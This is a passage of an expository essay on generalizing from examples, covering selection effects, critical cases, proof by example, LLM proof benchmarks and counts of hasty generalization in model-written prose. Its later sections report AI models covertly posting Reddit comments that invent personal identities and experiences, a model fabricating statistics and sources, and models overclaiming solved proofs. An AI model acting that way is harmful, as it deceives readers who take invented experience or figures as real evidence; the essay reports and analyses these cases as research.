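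Their model learns at two levels at once. At the lower level, it estimates the mix of colours in each bag. At the higher level, it estimates which values of *a* and *b* best describe the bags as a group. If most bags are all one colour, the model infers that *a* and *b* are small, and one marble from a new bag is then strong evidence of the colour of the rest.

Kemp and colleagues applied the model to the Barratos. They gave it invented data on twenty members of each of twenty other tribes. Within each tribe, everyone had the same skin colour and between 10% and 40% were obese. Given one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99% of the tribe would be brown-skinned but fewer than half would be obese. A comparison model that could not learn from the other tribes, and in effect kept *a* = *b* = 0.5, predicted 75% for both properties (1.5/2). Only the model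 that learned about variability reproduced the difference in the students' answers. The data were made up to suit the purpose, so the result is evidence that such learning is possible, not that the students had learned this way.

Experiments with small children give some support to the idea. Kemp and colleagues describe a study by Linda Smith and others, who taught 17-month-olds the names of four invented kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children an object of a new kind and asked them to pick another like it from three options. Children of that age do not usually favour shape, but these children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time. The model makes a similar choice, but it does not explain why children who had the same training without the names failed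 to apply the lesson to new kinds.

Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles, spread over different numbers of bags. The best way to teach it that bags are uniform was to use two marbles from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about variability within a bag, because measuring that requires at least two marbles from the same bag. Success stories can have the same problem. A reader who hears about one school that banned phones, one that abolished homework and one that started the day later can't tell how much the effect of a policy differs between schools, however many such stories she reads. She would learn more about this from two schools that tried the same policy than from two that tried different ones.

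This partly answers Russell's question about how people acquire rules about kinds. It doesn't fully answer Kelly's objection, because the model also starts with a weak assumption, built in by its designers, that bags tend to be uniform. Kemp and colleagues recognize the threat of a regress and suggest adding levels until the top assumption is simple or general enough that it could plausibly be innate.

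### Cases that someone went looking for

The calculations so far assume that nobody chose the case for its outcome. Suppose a policy succeeds at either 50% of schools or only 5%, and a reader considers the two equally likely at first. If the policy succeeded at a school picked at random, that outcome was ten times as likely under the 50% hypothesis (0.50 / 0.05), so the reader should now be about 91% confident in it.

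But suppose an advocate searches the records of 50 schools for a success and reports one. The reader learns only that at least one of the 50 succeeded. If the true rate is 50%, that was practically certain. If it is 5%, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.92. The report therefore favours the higher rate by only about 1.08 to 1, and the reader's confidence in that rate should rise from 50% to 52%. This weakening of the evidence is called the selection effect, and it also occurs when the advocate searches far fewer than 50 schools.

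| Schools searched | How strongly a reported success favours a 50% rate over a 5% rate | Confidence in the 50% rate, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen at random) | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 50 | 1.08 to 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.01 to 1 | 50% |

Inspecting the school more closely won't reveal the problem, but the advocate can fix it by reporting the whole search. "I looked at 50 schools and the policy succeeded at 24" is far better evidence for the 50% rate than one random success. A disappointing example can also be informative. If an advocate with access to 50 records offers a school where results barely improved, the reader may reasonably suspect that she found nothing better.

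Selection does no harm when the members of a kind are alike. A chemist could search 50 pure samples of bismuth for one that melts at 271°C, and the one she found would represent the others because they all melt at that temperature. Schools vary, so a single school is weak evidence about the others even when someone picks it at random, and it is weaker still when someone searches for a school that fits the claim.

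An invented case provides no evidence. Anyone can make up a successful school whatever the true success rate is, so the story is equally likely under every hypothesis and should not change the reader's confidence.

The number of cases an arguer could have searched therefore matters a great deal, and language models have made this number much larger. A columnist might look into five schools in an afternoon. A model with a search tool can go through hundreds of reports in minutes, and even without one it can draw on more success stories from its training text than any person could read. It can also write a convincing account of a school that doesn't exist. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a user who asks a model for the case in favour of phone bans has already specified which outcome to look for. The same is true of a lobbyist who gives this task to a research assistant,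 though the assistant can be asked how long the search took. If both sides in an AI debate search widely and each presents one vivid example of a school, the judge should be about as uncertain as she was before the debate.

People don't seem to find any of this intuitive. Nisbett and colleagues gave 157 students a problem about David, who had to choose between a small college and an Ivy League university. Several friends at the college were happy there, and several at the university had many complaints. David visited each for a day and got the opposite impression. Of the students who read this version, 74% advised him to choose the university, trusting one day's visit over his friends' much longer experience. When other students read that David had picked what to see at random, by dropping a pencil onto a list, only 56% recommended the university.

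Students trusted David's visits less when they were chosen at random, even though random choice made them better evidence. The method of selection apparently reminded students that a day on campus is a small sample. When Nisbett and colleagues let people compare the two versions directly, most who had a preference correctly thought the random visits were better evidence. A reader who sees only one story, and isn't told how it was chosen, doesn't get that reminder.

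### Critical cases and case reports

Choosing a case on purpose can also make it stronger evidence. A researcher may test a general claim on the case least likely to fit, reasoning that if the claim holds there, it will hold in easier cases too. Social scientists call this a critical case. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every large organization ends up controlled by a few leaders. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy. He thought that if even its members could not keep control of their party, there was little hope for organizations that cared less about democracy.

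A critical case is stronger evidence the less likely the rival hypothesis makes its outcome. Suppose one hypothesis is that phone bans help at most schools, and the other is that they help only where pupils use their phones constantly. A success at a school with heavy phone use hardly favours either, since both hypotheses predict it. At a school with very little phone use, the first hypothesis might put the chance that a ban helps at 60% and the second at 10%. A success there would favour the first hypothesis by 6 to 1.

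It is hard to know whether the ban helped. Suppose results rise half the time even where a ban makes no difference. The chance of a rise is then 80% on the first hypothesis (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) and 55% on the second (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), so a rise favours the first by only about 1.5 to 1. The less plausible it was that a ban would help at this school, the more plausible it is that something else raised the results. A critical case therefore needs better evidence about causes than an ordinary one. The researcher must also choose the case before knowing the outcome, or she may simply have searched for a surprising success. The two sides must also agree on which cases are hard. A critic of Michels could say that a party fighting elections under a hostile government had unusually strong reasons to centralize, which would make it a fairly easy case for his theory.

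Medical case reports, which describe a single patient, raise a different problem. In 2004 doctors in Wisconsin treated a 15-year-old girl with rabies by putting her into a coma and giving her antiviral drugs. She had never been vaccinated, and rabies kills almost all unvaccinated people who develop symptoms. Her survival proved that an unvaccinated patient can survive, and it also looked like strong evidence for the treatment. If one patient in a thousand would survive without the treatment and one in three with it, her survival favours the treatment by more than 300 to 1. A rise in one school's results could never support a phone ban so strongly. If results rise half the time anyway, a single rise can favour any remedy by at most 2 to 1, because even a perfect remedy could only double the chance of a rise.

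Doctors elsewhere tried the same treatment, and most of their patients died. The girl already had antibodies against the virus when she reached the hospital, and her doctors never managed to isolate the virus itself, so an unusual immune response or a mild strain may explain why she lived. Selection probably played a part too, because doctors all over the world try treatments on patients who are expected to die, and a survivor is much more likely to become a famous case report than another death. It was still reasonable to try the treatment on the next few patients, who had little to lose, but not to tell their families that it worked.

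Case reports are more dependable as warnings. If a patient develops a rash on a new drug, the rash clears when she stops taking it, and it returns when she starts again, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Her doctor needs to conclude only that the drug can cause a rash in some people, and other doctors can then watch for rashes in their own patients. Estimating how common the rash is would require studying many people who took the drug, including those who didn't get a rash.

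## Proof by example in mathematical reasoning

One case report can justify a warning about a drug, but mathematicians usually want to prove claims that hold without exception, such as for all numbers or all triangles. Proof by example is the mistake of treating such a claim as proved because it holds in the few cases someone tried. Mathematics has a clear standard of proof, so this mistake should be easier to count than hasty generalization in prose, but researchers who have counted it in language models' work report very different rates.

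### Why trying cases is not enough

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47. When *n* is 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had checked only the first forty cases might well conclude that the formula always gives primes. Inspecting the formula would have ruled this out sooner, because all three terms are divisible by 41 when *n* is 41.

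Other false patterns hold for many more cases before they fail. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is n = 906,150,257.

No number of cases is enough in general, either. The expression *n* + (*n*−1)(*n*−2)…(*n*−100) equals *n* for every whole number from 1 to 100, because one of the brackets is zero. At 101, its value differs from *n* by an enormous amount. Anyone who knows a finite list of tests in advance can build a similar formula that passes them all.

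Successful cases can still be evidence. Aberdein collects mathematicians' remarks about famous unsolved problems. One mathematician called the numerical support for a conjecture "overwhelming" but regarded the conjecture as unproved. Such evidence helps mathematicians decide which problems are worth years of work. But the early cases may be a poor sample. Aberdein gives the example of Hugh Montgomery's conjecture about the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. The first million zeros fit the conjecture poorly, but those around the trillionth fit it closely.

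### When cases do prove something

Checking every case is a valid proof if the list of cases is complete. *The Teaching of Proof*, by Ball, Hoyles and colleagues, describes a class of eight- and nine-year-olds whose teacher asked what amounts they could make with two coins from a pocket of pennies, nickels and dimes. The children found all six amounts, but their only reason for thinking the list was complete was that they couldn't find any more. They could have proved it by noting that the two coins are either the same kind, which gives three amounts, or different kinds, which gives three more.

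A finite check can settle a claim about infinitely many things. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) gives the four-colour theorem as an example of proof by cases. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. There are infinitely many maps, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that it was enough to check well over a thousand configurations, which they did by computer. The check proves the theorem only because they also proved that the list covers every map.

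Sometimes one representative case is enough, because the argument about it applies to all the others. Four months after the coin problem, the same children were trying to show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. They had listed many examples, such as 3 + 5 = 8 and 9 + 7 = 16, when two girls objected that numbers go on forever. The next day the class found a proof. An odd number of objects can be put into pairs with one left over, so when two odd numbers are added, the two left-over objects make a new pair. The sum 5 + 7 = 12 shows only that the claim holds for 5 and 7, but the children could have used those two numbers alone to explain the proof, since the pairing works the same way for any odd numbers.

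The Greek philosopher Proclus gave the same justification for geometry, in a passage that *Book I of Euclid's Elements and application of areas* (2025) quotes. He wrote that geometers may go from the figure they have drawn to all figures of that kind because they make no use of its particular qualities. In mathematics, then, the critical question about whether an example is typical can have a definite answer. A reader can check whether any step of the proof relies on a peculiarity of the case, which isn't possible with an example such as a school that banned phones.

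People often rely on such peculiarities. In a survey, Hoyles showed about 3,000 high-attaining English pupils a diagram that seemed to support a false claim about quadrilaterals. At age 13, 40% of them accepted the claim because of how the diagram looked. A year later, 48% accepted a similar claim, though that claim was harder to refute.

Mathematical induction also starts from a single case. *Direct and indirect methods of proof. The Lehmus-Steiner theorem* (2014) states that "we cannot prove something by example" and then explains how a proof can cover infinitely many cases by adding a rule that leads from each case to the next. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a faulty proof that lacks this rule. The proof is meant to show that 3^(2*n*) − 1 is divisible by 8 for every *n* from 1 upwards, but it checks only the first three values, 8, 80 and 728.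 We can repair it by noting that each value is 8 more than nine times the previous one. If one value is divisible by 8, the next must be too, so checking the first value is then enough to prove the claim.

### Testing an identity at random

Proof by example comes closest to being justified when the example is chosen at random. Suppose we want to know whether two polynomials are equal for all values of their variables. If they aren't, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of some degree *d*. In one variable, such a polynomial is zero for at most *d* values, so if we pick a value at random from a set *S*, the probability that the difference is zero there is at most *d*/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of values in the set. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same bound for several variables, where *d* is the total degree and we pick each variable's value independently from *S*.

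If the degree is 10 and the set has 1,000,000 values, a false identity passes one test with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. It passes two independent tests with probability at most one in ten billion. The trick expression above passes at each of the first hundred whole numbers, but it would fail 99.99% of the time at a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000.

In one variable, we don't even need randomness. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 10 can't vanish at eleven different values, so eleven successful cases prove the identity. We can generalize from a few cases here because the number of exceptions has a known limit, just as we can generalize from a sample of an element because such samples are generally uniform. The formula for primes and most inequalities have no such limit. The choice of cases matters too. People and models often start testing an inequality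 by setting all the variables to 1, which is an especially poor test because the two sides of many inequalities are equal there.

### A judge for toy cases

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often models treat examples as proof. Medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote the 200 test problems in their benchmark, IneqMath. About half ask for the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true, and the rest ask which relation, such as ≤ or ≥, holds between two expressions. These answers are easy to check automatically but also fairly easy to guess by trying a few values.

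The researchers asked 29 models for rigorous solutions. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others checked the reasoning for toy cases (convenient special cases, such as *a* = *b* = *c* = 1), logical gaps, rounded numbers treated as exact, and wrong arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the typical mistake on a problem comparing two expressions in three positive numbers. It found the two sides equal when all three numbers were 1, and the left side smaller for 1, 4 and 16. After a few more trials, it concluded that the left side is never larger. The answer was right, but GPT-4.1 gave no reason why it should hold for all positive numbers.

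The instructions for the toy-case judge let a solver use special values to explore a problem, to check when the two sides are equal, or to show that no relation always holds. The last use, refutation, is valid only if the arithmetic is right. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, once rejected a true inequality because it miscalculated one side as 5/16 instead of 9/16.

In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, the toy-case judge agreed with human labels on 73 of 80 solutions, an accuracy of 0.91. Its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) was 0.86, and its recall (the share of actual positives it found) was 0.97. A single general-purpose judge, asked to assess the answer and look for all four faults at once, agreed poorly with the human labels.

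The toy-case judge wrongly passed one solution that set *a* = *b* = *c*, correctly used calculus to find the minimum under that condition, and gave that minimum as the answer for all values. The solution covers infinitely many cases, but only those where *a* = *b* = *c*. The judge seems to have mistaken the correct calculus for a general proof.

The judge found improper generalization from toy cases in an average of 59.7% of solutions across the 24 models in the main results. Including the other five models lowers the average to about 54%. The judge's precision and recall imply that six of its seven disagreements with the human labels were the same kind of error, either false alarms or missed toy cases. Assuming the judge was equally reliable on the test problems, the true average for the 24 models would be about 55% if those six were false alarms and about 69% if they were missed toy cases.

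Logical gaps were even more common, at 85.0%, and can resemble proof by example. On one problem, OpenAI's o4-mini assumed that an expression in five variables must be largest when all five are equal, because the expression stays the same when the variables rotate. Sheng and colleagues class this as a logical gap, but it also treats a special case as if it settled the rest. The answer happened to be right, but the same reasoning fails for *a*² + *b*² when *a* and *b* are non-negative and add up to 2, because the expression is smallest when they are equal and largest when one of them is 0.

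Giving models the relevant theorems raised the share of fully sound solutions by up to 11 percentage points. But the published example of an improved solution contains an error. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + 4*abc*/3 for a triangle whose sides *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 3. Without a theorem, o4-mini tried particular triangles. With one, it showed that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² is at least 3 and that *abc* is at most 1, and concluded that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3. That doesn't follow, because *abc* can be less than 1, which makes the last term less than 4/3. The final answer is right, and Sheng and colleagues present the solution as correct.

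### What a clean score means

On the IneqMath leaderboard, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, avoided the toy-case error in 16% of its solutions, while GPT-5, released that August, avoided it in 95.5%. GPT-5's remaining 4.5% is small enough that the judge's mistakes could account for much of it.

Release date does not explain the difference. OpenAI's o3 came out in the same month as GPT-4.1 and scored 93.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out a month later and scored 25%. Models such as o3 and GPT-5 write long private reasoning before they answer, which may help, but many other models that do this still relied on toy cases.

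| Model | Right final answer | No toy-case error | No logical gap | Passed all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5, up to 30,000 tokens | 66.5% | 95.5% | 69.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, up to 10,000 tokens | 32.5% | 76.5% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, up to 30,000 tokens | 73.0% | 52.0% | 31.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

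Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scores almost as well as GPT-5 in the toy-case column, but none of its solutions passed all the judges. It got 14.5% of the answers right, less than the 18% that a solver would get by always giving the most frequent answer. A solution that just states its conclusion, or goes wrong through bad algebra, can do well in the toy-case column because it contains no toy case for the judge to flag.

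A model that runs out of space can seem to avoid toy-case errors for a similar reason. The limits in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When DeepSeek-V3.1's limit rose from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, its share of right answers more than doubled, but its share of solutions without a toy-case error fell from 76.5% to 52%. Presumably many of the shorter attempts stopped before reaching any conclusion, so they couldn't draw one from a few examples.

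It would be fairer to compare only solutions with right answers. The leaderboard doesn't report how many of these contained the error, but we can estimate limits from its other figures. Only 16% of GPT-4.1's solutions were free of the error and 40.5% had the right answer, so at least 60% of its right answers came with the error. For GPT-5 the share is at most about 7%, even if every flagged solution had the right answer. So GPT-5's improvement is real, although more than half of its solutions still failed at least one judge.

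### Why other studies found less of it

Mahdavi and colleagues used human graders instead of a model judge. Seven people with olympiad medals or doctoral training graded five models' solutions to 455 problems from the olympiad shortlists of 2009 to 2023 and labelled the fallacies in the faulty ones. Proof by example was one of six categories, but not the most common. Invented facts were the most common fallacy in four of the models and the second most common in the fifth.

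One of their examples of the fallacy concerns a labyrinth of *n* straight walls, no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. Where two walls cross, one door joins two of the four regions that meet there. The question is how many knights can always be placed so that no two can ever meet, however the doors are arranged within the rules. A model got answers of 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls, and concluded from these cases that the answer is *n* + 1.

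The pattern is correct, but proving it requires a general argument. The *n* walls create *n*(*n*+1)/2 + 1 regions and have *n*(*n*−1)/2 doors. Each door reduces the number of separate areas by at most one, so at least *n* + 1 areas remain, and each can hold a knight. A full proof must also show that some arrangement leaves no more than *n* + 1 areas. The model's solution included neither step.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize a bad proof. They gave each model correct solutions from a mathematics website and faulty ones written by models, first one at a time and then in pairs.

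| Model | Its own solutions that were fully correct | Correct solutions it accepted | Faulty solutions it accepted | Pairs in which it chose the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.8% | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0% | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 26% | 31% | 52% |

Only DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than guessing, which would pick the correct solution in half of the pairs. Three of the models accepted faulty solutions more often than correct ones. The correct solutions came from a website and the faulty ones from models, so a preference for the way models write could have affected the results. The models' confidence in their own solutions was also unreliable. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that models attempting that year's USA olympiad almost always claimed to have solved the problem,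 whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, found even less of this error. They tested ten models on their RFMDataset, which contains 200 proof problems from junior high school to undergraduate level, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the errors into ten types. One type was over-generalization, defined as drawing a universal conclusion from only a few special cases. It was far less common than logical violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs.

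The results probably disagree mainly because the tasks differ. In IneqMath the model has to find an unknown constant or relation. Trying values is a good way to find it, but stopping there is a mistake. In RFMDataset the problem already states what the model must prove, so trying values gets it no closer to an answer. Mahdavi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation because they tested the same models on both kinds of problem, with the same graders. Proof by example was more common when the problem asked for a final answer. It was also more common in algebra, combinatorics and number theory than in geometry, where there are fewer convenient numbers to try.

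The studies also divide by different totals. Sheng and colleagues report the share of all solutions that contain the error, while Guo and colleagues report the share of incorrect proofs that contain it. If a model writes 100 solutions and 50 are wrong, including 10 that rely on examples, the error rate is 10% of all solutions but 20% of the wrong ones. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, but the different totals can't explain why RFMDataset has the lower figure, since leaving out the correct proofs raises the share.

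Some of the difference may come from how judges label errors. A judge could reasonably call a proof that checks three cases and stops "incomplete" or "vague" instead of over-generalized. Guo and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people on whether each of 240 proofs was correct, but they did not check whether people would have chosen the same error types.

*The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) lists overgeneralization as a frequent error in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) lists overgeneralization as one of several error types in research-level proofs, and reports that unsupported inference was the most frequent error when models had no outside knowledge. Proof by example seems to be very common when a model can find the answer by experiment, and one of many faults on other problems.

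### Proofs that a computer checks

Models have improved a great deal since these studies, but their written proofs still needed checking in mid-2026. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 64.5 out of 100 on undergraduate proofs and 48.9 on problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Even the best model at checking proofs rejected only 55.8% of invalid ones for the right reason.

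A formal proof checker avoids this weakness. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, however convincing the argument seems. By late 2026 the leading models could write long proofs in Lean and had used it to solve famous open problems.

Those rules do not allow proof by example. To prove that every *n* has some property, a proof can introduce an arbitrary *n*, assuming only that it is a number of the right kind, and show that this *n* has the property. *Explanation* (2023) calls such a proof generic and points out that it loses its generality when a particular term replaces the variable. A proof that 3 has the property proves a different statement, so Lean will not accept it in place of the general proof.

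If a model checks only *n* = 1, 2 and 3, Lean still requires a proof for all the other values. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) has an error category for proofs that end with unsolved goals, including those with an incomplete list of cases. A model could fill the gap with the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, but Lean reports this and the evaluation counts the attempt as a failure.

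Lean accepts a proof that checks every member of a finite list, gives one counterexample to disprove a general claim, or combines a first case with an inductive step. It doesn't accept a random test of an identity as proof, however small the chance of error, so the model would have to prove the identity by algebra.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a model translates "every whole number" as "every whole number below 100", it can prove the statement by checking each one, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Someone who understands the original claim still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

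## How often model-written prose generalizes too far

Hasty generalization in prose is harder to count than proof by example in mathematics, because someone has to read each essay and decide whether its examples support its conclusion. A proof checker such as Lean can't do this. The closest thing to a direct count covers model-written comments secretly posted on Reddit, a discussion website, in 2024 and 2025. About one in five seemed to draw a general conclusion from isolated cases, but the material was unusual and the classification imperfect. Most of the other evidence is indirect and concerns related habits, such as inventing statistics or stating the conclusions of scientific studies too broadly.

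### What a count would need

A good count would start with a random sample of arguments that models wrote for ordinary users. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) describes a benchmark for testing whether models resist fallacies, but its hasty generalizations were written on request, so they can't show how often the mistake normally occurs. The benchmark requires each one to cite an isolated example, such as "my neighbor", and aggressively claim that it proves a universal rule. Few people argue so crudely, and the phone-ban argument wouldn't qualify because "phone bans raise results" isn't a universal claim.

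The rate also depends on whether one counts arguments or essays. If every essay in a sample makes ten arguments, and one of the ten generalizes from a single school, the rate is 10% of arguments but 100% of essays.

The hardest part is telling whether an example serves as evidence or as illustration. One workable rule is to delete the example and see whether the general claim still has any support.

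Even with clear rules, careful readers will disagree. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) asked seven trained students whether each of 620 online posts and comments contained a story. Their agreement was only 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some students were consistently stricter than others, so two competent teams could report quite different rates for the same texts.

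### One in five covert comments

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit banned the accounts and allowed the moderators to release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 comments.

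They had a model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment for eight kinds of biased reasoning. The label closest to hasty generalization was "law of small numbers", psychologists' term for treating a small sample as if it were a large one. A comment qualified if it gave an isolated anecdote or a short run of events and followed it with a universal or probabilistic claim, but not if it only described a personal experience. The model applied this label to 313 comments, or 20.4%.

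The coder applied a looser label, "availability heuristic", to the 43.8% of comments that used a vivid or recent case as implicit evidence of how common something is. Some comments may have both labels, so the share with at least one is between 43.8% and 64.2%. The rate is therefore about a fifth if the arguer has to state the general claim outright, but could be more than half if implying it is enough.

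These labels don't always identify a mistake. In one published example, the model accuses a user of advocating intellectual aristocracy, then claims to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. The coder labelled this availability. Such workers would be a valid counterexample if the user had said that people without degrees never understand politics, but weak evidence that construction workers in general understand it. The model had never met any construction workers, however, so its anecdote was not evidence of anything.

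Invented experience was common in these comments. According to the coder, 42.9% included a first-person claim to a social, professional or personal identity, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. A reader who thinks a person wrote the comment will give an invented story as much weight as a real one.

The comments are a poor guide to what models write for ordinary users. Most came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, and others from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum. The researchers also told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations. For each post the system generated 16 replies, and a model judge picked the one to publish. If the judge always picked a reply that generalized from an anecdote when one was available, a rate of only 1.4% among the candidates would produce a rate of 20.4% among the published comments.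 If the judge tended to reject such replies, the rate among the candidates was higher than 20.4%.

### Correcting for the coder's mistakes

A detector that is usually right can still give a misleading rate when the error it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,600 essays contain a hasty generalization. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning it flags 90% of the essays that contain one, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning it passes 90% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty essays and mistakenly flags 150 of the other 1,500, so most of its 240 flags are wrong. It has flagged 15% of all the essays, although the true rate is 6.25%.

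We can work backwards from the flagged rate. Flags come from faulty essays that the detector catches and sound essays that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25%.

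The correction also changes comparisons between models. If the same detector flags 15% of one model's essays and 20% of another's, the true rates are 6.25% and 12.5%. The second model makes the mistake twice as often, although it gets only a third more flags. At a flagged rate of 10%, the estimated true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

A detector can be accurate on a test set and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags elsewhere, because test sets often contain about as many faulty texts as sound ones. In such a set, 90% of the flags from the detector in this example would be correct, compared with only 37.5% among the 1,600 essays.

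Jaidka and Ahmed checked their coder against two human raters on 50 examples for each label. On the law of small numbers, its accuracy was 90% according to one rater and 98% according to the other. The flagged rate of 20.4% would imply a true rate of 13% if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, or 19% if both were 0.98. These estimates are only illustrative, because accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from missed cases. If the coder mostly missed cases, the true rate would be above 20.4%. Jaidka and Ahmed also warn that the coder's real accuracy is probably lower, because they had used the same examples to improve its instructions.

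The formula corrects only for differences between the detector and the human raters. The two raters agreed on 88% of the examples for this label, and no formula can determine which of them was right about the rest.

### Whether people do it less

Jaidka and Ahmed did not code human comments from the same threads, so there is no comparable figure for people. Feng and Hirst's study of argumentation schemes shows that people often argue from examples, but it does not measure how often they rely on too few.

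Nabhani and colleagues found a story in 43% of the posts and comments they sampled from the same Reddit forum. But they had picked the 100 discussions that seemed richest in stories, so the share across the forum is presumably lower. And not every story supports a generalization. In one of their examples, a user calls "be yourself" totally useless advice. Another replies that several people had to tell him this before he began acting more like himself on dates. The first user reasonably changes his mind, since one person helped by the advice is enough to show that it isn't totally useless.

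A fair comparison would also have to account for length. The median comment in the larger collection that Nabhani and colleagues drew from was 59 words long, while the median covert comment was 226. If every 59 words of anyone's writing had an independent 6% chance of containing a hasty generalization, about 6% of typical human comments would contain one, compared with about 21% of typical model comments, even though people and models made the mistake equally often per word.

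### Statistics instead of stories

When models write argumentative essays, they seem to rely less on personal experience than people do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. A model judge labelled the types of argument in each essay. Essays written without the model drew more on personal experience, while those in which it wrote much of the text used more statistics and expert opinion.

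Abdulhai and colleagues also had three newer models revise students' essays about self-driving cars, and found that the models often removed anecdotes and examples. One student listed arguments on both sides and wrote that the benefits came to the forefront. GPT-5 mini changed this to say that "a careful assessment" shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. The revised paragraph sounds better supported but contains no more evidence.

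Developers who want a persuasive model have a reason to favour facts over stories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, and randomly assigned the models strategies such as storytelling or giving facts and evidence. Telling models to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the simple instruction by more than 1.4 points.

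Newer models can produce many factual claims in a single conversation. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models told to provide information made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The human persuaders, who included champion debaters, said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts.

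But a conversation with many factual claims can still contain many hasty generalizations. "Results rose at one school after it banned phones" is a checkable claim, and 37 checkable claims could all be anecdotes like this one. Neither team reports how many claims concerned single cases and how many concerned whole populations.

The facts may also be false, so replacing a story with a statistic can mean replacing a real case with an inaccurate figure. In the 2025 experiments, 78% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate in fact-checking under other strategies, but only 62% were when its instructions emphasized facts.

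In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) told GPT-4o mini that it could make up statistics and sources if it found no real ones. It readily did so, and in one debate it cited a study in which 62% of users believed that moderation leads to healthier discussion. Because the model had permission, the experiment doesn't show how often models invent figures unprompted. An invented statistic can be more misleading than a made-up anecdote, because a reader who has learned to ask for a larger sample will think she has been given one.

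Models also shift their positions in response to users' personal stories. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, ran an experiment with 266 people, most of whom debated a controversial topic with a model. When a participant told a personal story, the model's position shifted in its next reply 40% of the time, about as often as after a logical argument (41%). One participant said that a community service requirement at school had led her to love volunteering. The model replied that her story showed how a requirement "can spark a passion for volunteering". One case can show no more than that, but the model also moved closer to her view that schools should require community service.

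The influence may also run the other way. Participants who changed their opinion most often rated replies as persuasive when the model used a personal story, at 50%. These replies often drew on stories the participants had told. The figures are rough because the model that labelled the strategies was only about 73% accurate.

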